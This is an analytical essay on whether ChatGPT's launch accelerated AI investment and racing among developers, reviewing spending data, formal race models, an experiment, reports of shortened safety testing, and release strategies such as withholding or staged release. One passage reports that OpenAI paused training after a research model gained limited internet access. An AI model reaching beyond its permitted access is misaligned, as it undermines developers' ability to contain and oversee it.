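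Google is the other likely source of an early chatbot. NDTV quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that in a different world the company would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. Pichai was speaking with hindsight and had a reason to make Google look less far behind, but the company had a working conversational model in 2021. OpenAI's fear of being beaten to a launch also suggests that a rival launch was plausible.

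There are also reasons to doubt that the gap was about to close. GPT-3 had been available to developers for almost two and a half years, and better models for almost a year, without most investors noticing. Habryka added that only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had many of the same people, had set up their own RLHF training, so a rival's chatbot might have been much worse.

Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot supported this. It came out in February 2023 and soon insulted some users. Habryka called it economically unviable, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and that Google's LaMDA, which was trained without RLHF, did not repeat itself as Bing's chatbot did. Even if Habryka was right about Bing, a poor rival chatbot would probably have delayed the change in investors' beliefs only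 until OpenAI released a good one. The delay would have been short, because OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4 with a few chatbots for the public.

The Microsoft deal is the clearest case of an investment that was already being negotiated before ChatGPT launched. The talks were public by October 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that documents sent to investors gave the end of that year as the target for closing a deal. OpenAI probably prepared at least the outline of those documents before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

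The proposed valuation was about $29 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) reports that a 2021 share sale implied a value of nearly $20 billion. The total increase was therefore about $9 billion, which supports Christiano's doubt that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion. However, venture funding was in a slump, so the valuation might have fallen without ChatGPT. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* described the valuation as high for a company that had not yet worked out its business model, so investors were clearly paying for expected growth. ChatGPT's first weeks may have made them more willing to accept the price.

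### What the spending figures since 2023 can settle

Habryka's total for 2023 now looks too high unless it includes a lot of spending that had little to do with AI. The four large technology companies' capital expenditure and worldwide AI start-up funding total about $200–245 billion, but much of the capital expenditure paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Another commenter had guessed that the big companies would put about $50 billion into AI that year. Adding start-up funding to that guess gives roughly $90–140 billion.

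With a smaller total, the same $10 billion would be a rise of 7% to 11%, which the model converts to six to nine weeks at the faster growth rate. This is closer to Habryka's estimate than to Christiano's. But the smaller total also leaves out much of the spending that does little for AGI, so it needs a smaller multiplier, or perhaps none.

ChatGPT plausibly increased AI investment by around $10 billion in 2023. American AI start-ups raised $5 billion to $6 billion more than their earlier trend, or about $18 billion more than they would have if their funding had fallen as steeply as other start-ups' did. Microsoft spent roughly $9 billion extra on AI, some of it planned before the launch. Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because start-ups spend part of what they raise on computing from companies like Microsoft.

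The evidence from Google fits Habryka's account least well. He expected much of the increase in investment to come from inside the company, but Google's capital expenditure barely rose in 2023. If Google instead moved existing machines and researchers to AI, ChatGPT affected competition more than it affected investment.

The much larger growth in spending since 2024 fits both views, so it doesn't show which is right. If ChatGPT started a cycle of revenue and investment, spending should have kept growing faster than before, and it has. But if investment follows what AI systems can do and what customers will pay for them, spending should also have kept growing, because the models improved and revenue rose. If ChatGPT permanently raised spending by 5%, the launch would account for about $35 billion of the roughly $730 billion that the four companies expect to spend in 2026, but at current rates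 that is only about four weeks of growth.

Overall, the spending record favours Christiano's view that the launch mostly moved money forward by weeks or a few months, although it can't rule out Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks. The estimate depends heavily on how fast spending would have grown without ChatGPT. If the four companies' spending had grown by only 28% a year after 2023, it would not have reached $730 billion until 2029. Crediting ChatGPT with all the faster growth would therefore mean that it brought this spending forward by more than three years. Neither Habryka nor Christiano suggested anything close to that, and later events make it very unlikely. The large technology companies raised their budgets just after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken investors' confidence, and Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars mainly on sales to businesses. Both suggest that by then the boom could continue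 without the excitement of late 2022.

### The number of rivals

Habryka was more worried about new competitors than about lost weeks, and Christiano suggested that more people entering the field might be the more important effect. A formula for how much time a launch moves things forward does not capture this effect. If a launch leads someone to found a company that would not otherwise have existed, that company can keep competing long after investment has returned to its earlier path.

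Habryka was thinking mainly of Google and Microsoft, which he considered much less careful than the leading AI laboratories of the time. He feared that regulation would be much harder once both had committed to AI. Another commenter thought they might instead welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Both companies did commit to AI, but Google already owned DeepMind and had trained some of the largest language models, and Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019. ChatGPT therefore probably affected how urgently they worked more than whether they would compete.

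New developers also appeared, as Habryka had feared, but most would probably have appeared without ChatGPT, though perhaps slightly later. xAI has the clearest link to ChatGPT, but Elon Musk could have made the same complaint about a GPT-4 chatbot a few months later. Mistral's founders already had their research records, and DeepSeek's parent company already had its chips.

A delay could have had a lasting effect where a decision depended on timing, for example if a founder had taken another job or an investor had spent the money elsewhere. No one has good evidence on how often that would have happened. The launch also made politicians and the public pay attention to AI sooner. If their attention leads to effective regulation, delaying ChatGPT would have delayed the regulation too. Habryka's and Christiano's estimates, both in weeks, don't subtract anything for this.

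## Whether more money makes developers race and cut safety work

Oliver Habryka's fear of new competitors is based on the idea that developers are less careful when they have more competition. That idea needs its own evidence, because money can affect competition in several ways. If investors give $2 billion to a new developer, the leaders have one more rival. Giving it to the company in second place may shrink the leader's margin, while giving it to the leader may widen that margin. Investors can also raise the prize developers expect for winning, or help every developer work faster. Any of these companies can also spend some of the money on safety research, testing or security.

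Researchers have built simple models that separate these effects. The models help show which effects of money would make a race more dangerous, and under what assumptions, but they can't show how developers actually behave.

### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer.

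| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability, which the model draws at random | 0 to *μ* |
| *μ* | How much capability matters compared with skipping precautions | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

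The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.75, the chance of disaster is 25% and neither has a reason to change. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.0067 (0.01 ÷ 1.5). Winning is worth 0.75 more to the team than losing, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut would add 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which would lower its expected payoff by the same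 0.005.

With a third team, each team wins only a third of the time, so its loss from the same cut falls to 0.0033, while the gain is still 0.005. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

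| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 43.8% | 39.8% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding a third team usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

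When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. Money that helps the second-placed team catch up is therefore dangerous in this model, even if no new team enters.

### What a public launch changes in the model

A launch that draws money into a new frontier developer adds a team to the race, and it can also increase enmity between teams. For example, Google had more to lose from OpenAI's success once a chatbot threatened its search business. In the model, with two fully informed teams, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from about 30% to 52%.

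Rivals also learn from a launch, but this may matter less. Google already had a good idea of what its own chatbot could do in 2022, so it mainly learned about OpenAI from ChatGPT's launch. In the table, learning about other teams raises the risk by at most two percentage points at full enmity and lowers it by about four at half enmity. But these are averages over many possible races, and a launch that reveals a very narrow lead would be more dangerous than the average suggests.

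Visibility may even help developers slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes this argument about firms that agree to limit their pace, assuming that rivals can observe a firm's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

If money raised every team's capability by the same amount, nothing would change in the model when all capabilities are known, because only the differences between teams matter. This is a weakness, because the model doesn't represent time and so leaves out the danger that faster progress gives researchers less time to work out how to make AI safe. Teams in the model also can't use money to make their AI safer. And the race ends with the first success, while today's developers compete again with every release and can lose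 customers if a product fails.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe, so the model has two equations:

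*p* = *B* × *Xₚ*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *Xₛ*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the computing power spent on performance and safety, *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents *β* and *α* describe how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power, and *θ* describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. *A* and *B* are constants.

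If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance of safety. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the budget raises that chance to about 83%. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling the budget lowers it to about 77%, even though safety spending has also doubled.

Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition applies when identical developers compete. Cheaper computing reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*, and increases it if *θ* is smaller. Investors who pay for a developer's computing have much the same effect as a price cut, so extra investment could increase or reduce safety, depending on how fast safety problems grow as models improve. They note that researchers know far less about how safety scales with computing power than about how performance does.

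The effect also depends on who gets the money and how much they get. In the model, a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely. But a subsidy large enough to leave the others practically unable to compete makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win and still spend heavily on safety. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, while helping a much more careful one usually increases it.

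Recent funding seems to be financing a close race rather than deciding it. In 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $65 billion within two months of each other, and neither gained a large enough lead to put the other out of the race.

### A bigger prize or more rivals

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of the number of developers and the size of the prize for winning. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

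| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with early arrival half as important for the prize | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three developers, with early arrival irrelevant to the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under the common pace that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

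The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce that speed. The table is therefore useful for comparing causes, but not as a forecast.

In the model, delay usually reduces danger because safety research continues in the meantime. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least

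*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly early arrival affects the chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. A common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. A developer racing alone asks for so much more because it bears only a third of the danger it adds, and because a month's delay may hand the prize to a rival.

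Under this formula, *π* and the threshold stay the same if investors double both the value of every developer and the prize for winning. If only the prize doubles, *π* rises to two-thirds and the threshold to about 10.8%, slightly higher than with a fourth developer. So a general rise in AI valuations need not intensify the race, but a belief that the winner will take most of the market would intensify it.

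Gan also tested what happens if every developer must devote more computing power to safety. When that share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Developers give up part of this large improvement by raising the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%, so money for safety works less well if it makes developers feel they can go faster.

### How people behave in an experimental race

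All these models assume that developers calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed pairs of people choosing "safe" or "unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round.

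The experiment did not confirm what the researchers had predicted. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move, other things being equal.

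Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which is the finding in the paper's title, but this result is less secure because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risk-taking, which could make one developer's carelessness spread. But it did not vary how much money players had, so it provides little evidence about whether investment causes that carelessness in the first place.

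### What "race dynamics" can mean

Real developers have more options than safe or unsafe development. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people who worry about AI risk argued over whether the release had been "bad for race dynamics". The phrase can refer to several ways a rival might respond.

A rival might rush its next release. If OpenAI had released a model three months earlier than planned, it would have had to take the time from training, fine-tuning, safety testing or product development. It could hardly have shortened training much if it wanted to beat Claude 3, so it would most likely have cut safety testing or product work.

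A rival might also move people and chips from safety research to capabilities. Existing staff are hard to move because they may have the wrong skills and little desire to switch. Redirecting future hires and chips is much easier, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because no team would shrink.

A rival might also learn something from the new model about how to build a better one. This could bring dangerous systems closer even if no one cut any safety tests, so some participants found it confusing to call such learning "racing".

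Defenders of the Claude 3 release doubted that it would hurry OpenAI. They noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, "Pi Day", which suggested that it had some freedom to choose its dates. Critics replied that Sam Altman would not let people keep believing that Claude was better than ChatGPT. But even if Claude 3 made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, the company could wait to do so until its next model was ready, without changing its research. A more convincing objection was that other companies might race too, since a crowded market might also make companies such as Microsoft spend more.

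Some people also argued that the release could improve safety, because a careful developer near the frontier can set standards that others copy, such as promises to add safeguards as models become more capable. This helps only if the standards are good enough, and some critics feared that everyone would copy measures that don't work.

Much of this was informed guesswork, but separating the mechanisms is useful because each leaves different evidence. For example, rushing should show up in testing times and release dates, while the diversion of future resources would show up only in budgets, which developers rarely publish.

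### Google and Meta after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, releasing AI products to the public had often made large companies more cautious. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to make racist statements. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) argues that OpenAI moved first because, as a small company, it had less money and reputation at risk.

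ChatGPT's release put pressure on Google and Meta to move faster, according to six current and former employees interviewed for the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval process. Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms, according to a New York Times report that the Inquirer cites.

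This is some of the best evidence that a consumer launch put pressure on safety work. The timing fits, and the proposal concerned safety review, not just the speed of product development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's chatbot, released three months before ChatGPT, had been boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT showed that the public would put up with mistakes in return for a more interesting product.

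A proposal for faster review does not prove that Google skipped any particular check. Both companies said they still took care over what they released. Some of the caution they gave up had been about bad publicity and lost advertising revenue. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought the people warning about harms had never had much power there: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

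Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* reports a similar complaint about the launch of Gemini, Google's later family of models. A former employee said reviewers could ask product teams to test for problems but that the teams could refuse. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show that reviews were stricter before ChatGPT.

Google's capital expenditure hardly rose in 2023, so the pressure on its safety reviews probably came directly from a rival product rather than through an investment surge.

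CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how companies can signal restraint through their release decisions. These signals matter only because rivals watch each other closely.

### Testing times and release dates

The best-known figure for shortened testing is about OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days to evaluate the later model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* gives the same comparison and quotes a tester who called the change "reckless". Both articles rely on a Financial Times report from April 2025, so they are not independent evidence. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter.

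The accounts of eight sources make it likely that testers had much less time. Some said the reason was that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But comparing six months with a few days may exaggerate how much less careful the testing became. Testers may have needed less time for a model that resembled earlier ones, and better tools can speed up some tests.

The dates also suggest that ChatGPT's success did not lead directly to less testing. If GPT-4's six months of testing ended with its release in March 2023, more than half of that period came after ChatGPT's launch, when the public and investors were most excited. The reported cuts to testing came two years later, when several rivals had models of similar quality. This timing fits Armstrong and colleagues' result about a narrow lead better than the idea that a sudden inflow of money makes developers careless.

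Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety evaluation report, in apparent violation of its promises to governments to publish such evaluations of its models. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, found that the report appeared weeks after the model, and quoted a governance expert who called it "meager". Google may have tested the model on time, but outsiders could not check the results before people started to use the model.

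In July 2026, American developers responded within days to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the performance index, and Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Nobody can train and test a leading model in a few days, so these models must have been nearly ready. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer rival launches, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

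If a developer had finished its safety tests long before, it might respond quickly with no loss of safety. If it was still testing, the last weeks of testing would be the easiest part of the schedule to cut. The release dates alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and the companies may have planned the same dates before they knew about Kimi K3.

Voss (2026) also reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, under competitive pressure in February 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. If Voss is right about the reason, plenty of money did not protect the company from pressure to keep up. But the timing does not show that the money caused the change.

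### Developers that slowed down

Venture funding and spending on data centres both reached records in 2026, yet OpenAI reportedly paused training twice that year, which suggests that more money does not always lead to more racing. According to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August, when cybersecurity researchers gave one of its models the highest risk rating in the company's own safety framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

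The autumn pause is significant because it affected training, which matters most in a race. OpenAI paused while Anthropic was preparing to go public and Google was spending more than ever. A company that feared losing everything by falling a few days behind would not have paused then.

But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI was responding to a specific failure. A developer that can't contain its own models has selfish reasons to stop, so the pause doesn't show that it would give up a lead to protect other people. Money may have made pausing easier, since OpenAI had raised $122 billion that spring and could afford idle chips. It may also have shortened the pause, because investors expected growth. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

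There are other signs that money and safety work can grow together. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, although many people questioned how advanced the science was and how independent the evaluators were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on whether these work in the long term. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing still risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

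Total spending on safety would not answer the question anyway. Suppose a developer raises its safety budget from $100 million to $300 million and its capabilities budget from $1 billion to $6 billion. Its safety spending has tripled, but safety's share of the two budgets combined has fallen from about 9% to 5%. If racing is defined as spending less on safety, the developer has become more careful. Whether its models are safer depends on how much harder they are to control, which *θ* represents in Jensen and colleagues' model.

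### Public concern and regulation

Products that people can see and use may also lead governments to slow developers down. By 2026, the American government was much more involved in releases. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce lifted restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models at the end of June. It describes the government's approach as volatile and harmful to safety efforts worldwide.

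TechCrunch's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), as CSET summarises it, points to a lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve models, including OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Such a process could still make developers test more carefully, but outsiders can't judge whether it does. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a government centre test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this voluntary arrangement to a mandatory one.

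Consumer launches probably explain little of this. ChatGPT made AI a political subject, and politicians might have paid less attention to a technology that only programmers used. But the restrictions of 2026 were mostly about what the newest models could do. According to CSET, TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes how leading developers are increasingly limiting access to their most capable models because of cybersecurity and biology risks. Those risks would have worried governments even if the public had never used a chatbot.

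Regulation can also fail to slow the race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop new models. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow development, because each developer still gains as much as before from arriving early.

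## Release choices for a developer that wants to avoid a race

A developer that has finished a strong model can launch it to the public immediately, launch it later or with less publicity, keep it to itself, sell it only to businesses, give access to a few selected users, or release improvements in small steps. Each choice changes what rivals, customers and investors learn about the model, and when.

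### Withholding a finished model

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In March 2023, it wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given another reason in a podcast interview reported by NDTV. Anthropic worried that a launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Amodei thought the race had started, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He thinks waiting probably gained the world a few months, but that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

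By waiting to release Claude, Anthropic delayed the rush into AI probably by no more than a few months. If it had launched Claude at the end of May 2022 and the public had reacted as it later did to ChatGPT, the rush would have started six months earlier. But preparing a launch would have taken time, and the chatbot might have attracted less attention because few people had heard of Anthropic. Any delay to powerful AI would have been even shorter. Waiting hurt Anthropic commercially but did not cripple the company, whose valuation later overtook OpenAI's.

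CSET treats Anthropic's delay as a *costly signal*, an action that makes a stated intention more believable because the sender loses something by taking it or would lose something by backing down. A developer can send such a signal in four ways. It can tie its hands with a public promise, spend money at the outset on something like testing facilities, commit to losses that come later, or take on a burden now that it may recover from, such as making a model easier to interpret. CSET puts Anthropic's delay in the third group, presumably because Anthropic lost potential customers while it waited. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

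However, few outsiders knew in 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot, so holding it back can hardly have reassured OpenAI. The decision could still give Anthropic a reputation for restraint once people heard about it.

Withholding Claude may even have backfired. In an online discussion, one participant speculated that people at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that this helped to prompt ChatGPT. The participant gave this a probability of only about 30% and cited no source. It would fit Kevin Roose's report that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would launch first, but they could have feared that without knowing about Claude. If the story is true, OpenAI learned that a rival had a good chatbot but not that the rival meant to hold it back.

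Another participant replied that OpenAI was still responsible for launching ChatGPT. The participant added that a leak speeds up development less than a public demonstration does, and a demonstration less than a product. By that ranking, even if word got out, Anthropic's choice was better than launching, though worse than keeping the model completely secret.

### Delay and quiet release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters how changes in the release's timing, communication and method of commercialisation would affect a race. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, describes the exercise in a section on "acceleration". OpenAI was worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. It judged the forecasters' expertise by their record in forecasting competitions. They predicted less acceleration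 if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3.

OpenAI cautioned, based on its recent launches, that low-key communication can have limited effect when people can easily use a new capability. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, which began as a low-key research preview, fits the description. Even if a developer doesn't advertise a chatbot, users can draw attention to it by posting their conversations.

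OpenAI did not publish how many forecasters took part, which indicators of acceleration they predicted or how large they expected the effects to be. It also gave no result for the method of commercialisation, which comes closest to the question of whether a consumer launch causes more racing than a business release. The two published predictions are therefore informed opinions about the direction of an effect, with no estimate of its size that a developer could weigh against lost revenue.

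OpenAI also did not explain why it decided against the extra six months. It said concern about acceleration was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, but it did not say how much of that time it would have needed for testing anyway. Another six months would have moved the launch to mid-September 2023. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude had both come out in March, so the public would have had other new chatbots to try while OpenAI waited.

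OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's effects abroad would most likely come through greater demand for competing products there, though it called its forecasting method experimental. Quieter publicity would do little to prevent that demand once people had seen what the product could do.

OpenAI signaled care by publishing the GPT-4 system card, which described the model's faults to the public. But CSET argues that the success of ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. Rivals probably paid more attention to a product with tens of millions of users than to a document about risks.

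Delaying a launch also slows development less than it used to, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. A developer that used such a model internally without releasing it could get further ahead while appearing to hold back.

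Two of Anthropic's recent measures therefore apply to development rather than release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Unlike withholding a product, these delays slow Anthropic's research.

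### Selling only to businesses or to selected users

A business release is meant to earn money without giving the public a product to talk about. The developer gives up consumer revenue and the familiarity that leads people to ask for the same product at work. Releasing to businesses kept GPT-3 mostly out of the public eye in 2020, but it did much less to keep attention off Claude Code in 2025, and OpenAI responded within about two months. Rival developers employ many programmers, who will notice a good coding tool whether or not the public does.

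The developer could forbid general chatbots in its contracts so that business customers don't put its model into a public app, but it would lose some of its highest-paying customers.

Developers usually restrict a model to selected users to prevent misuse rather than to avoid a race, and the restriction may do little to calm rivals. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Competitors learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model they might need to match.

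A developer could instead tell only the people who need to know. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises policymakers to consider how to reveal an AI capability "and through which channels", not just whether to reveal it. A company that finds a dangerous capability could inform a government testing centre and the makers of vulnerable software, and publish the details later. Rivals would learn less, but organisations outside the selected group would have less time to prepare, and independent researchers could not check the company's claims.

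### Public release in small steps

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models to the public as they improve. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, partly because it expected very powerful AI to arrive as a sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company now expects a continuous series of more capable systems. If so, developers can observe how people use and misuse the current system and learn how to make the next one safe. Schools, companies and governments can also adapt while the systems are still limited. If developers hide their progress, the perception gap widens, and the public eventually faces several years of change at once.

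Small steps reduce total disruption only if disruption grows more than proportionally with the size of a step. Suppose AI improves by one unit a month, and a developer can release each improvement monthly or all twelve together at the end of the year. If disruption is proportional to the size of the step, both plans cause the same amount. If it grows with the square of the step, the monthly releases cause 12 units of disruption in total (12 × 1²) and the yearly release causes 144 (12²). OpenAI's argument depends on disruption growing in something like this second way, which is plausible when institutions can cope with small changes but not large ones.

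The rush after ChatGPT somewhat supports this view, which resembles Paul Christiano's worry about spending that catches up abruptly. More frequent releases between 2020 and 2022 might have spread the reaction out, but they might also have started it two years earlier.

Critics reply that each release feeds the race by giving rivals a new target and customers a reason to switch, so more frequent launches create more pressure to hurry. One commenter argued in 2023 that OpenAI could have stayed with GPT-4 longer, without adding tools such as its code interpreter, if Anthropic had not been close behind. The argument for gradual release also suits a company that earns money from releases, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to reject it.

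A developer can compromise by releasing in steps but staying slightly behind the best model already available. It still earns revenue and learns from users, but gives its rivals nothing new to match. Some early investors in Anthropic, including Dustin Moskovitz, believed this was the company's policy. Some employees later described it as the company's strategy at the time but said it had never been an explicit commitment. The practice had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on its competitors' models.

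Investors have little reason to put billions of dollars into a frontier model that its developer has promised to keep in second place. A developer that relies on an investment surge to pay for computing may therefore have to give up this form of restraint, even if it still believes in it.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple example shows how much a developer can gain by waiting. Suppose it has finished a chatbot and a rival will launch a similar one in *T* months, whatever the developer does. By waiting, it can delay the rush by at most *T* months. It loses profit of *r* for each of those months. It also loses lasting advantages worth *L* by letting the rival go first, such as customers who keep using the first product they try. The cost of each month gained is

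(*r* × *T* + *L*) ÷ *T* = *r* + *L* ÷ *T*

The lasting loss, *L*, is the same whether the rival launches next month or next year, so a shorter wait means a larger loss for each month gained.

The wait for the first rival launch is shorter when there are more rivals. If each rival is equally likely to launch at any time in the next 12 months, independently of the others, the first of *n* rivals launches after 12 ÷ (*n* + 1) months on average. The table assumes that *r* is $50 million and *L* is $900 million.

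| Rivals | Average months until one launches | Total cost of waiting | Cost per month gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $1,200m | $200m |
| 3 | 3 | $1,050m | $350m |
| 5 | 2 | $1,000m | $500m |
| 11 | 1 | $950m | $950m |

A developer willing to pay $300 million to delay the rush by a month would wait if it had one rival and launch if it had three. Waiting costs about the same in total either way, but with three rivals it delays the rush only half as long.

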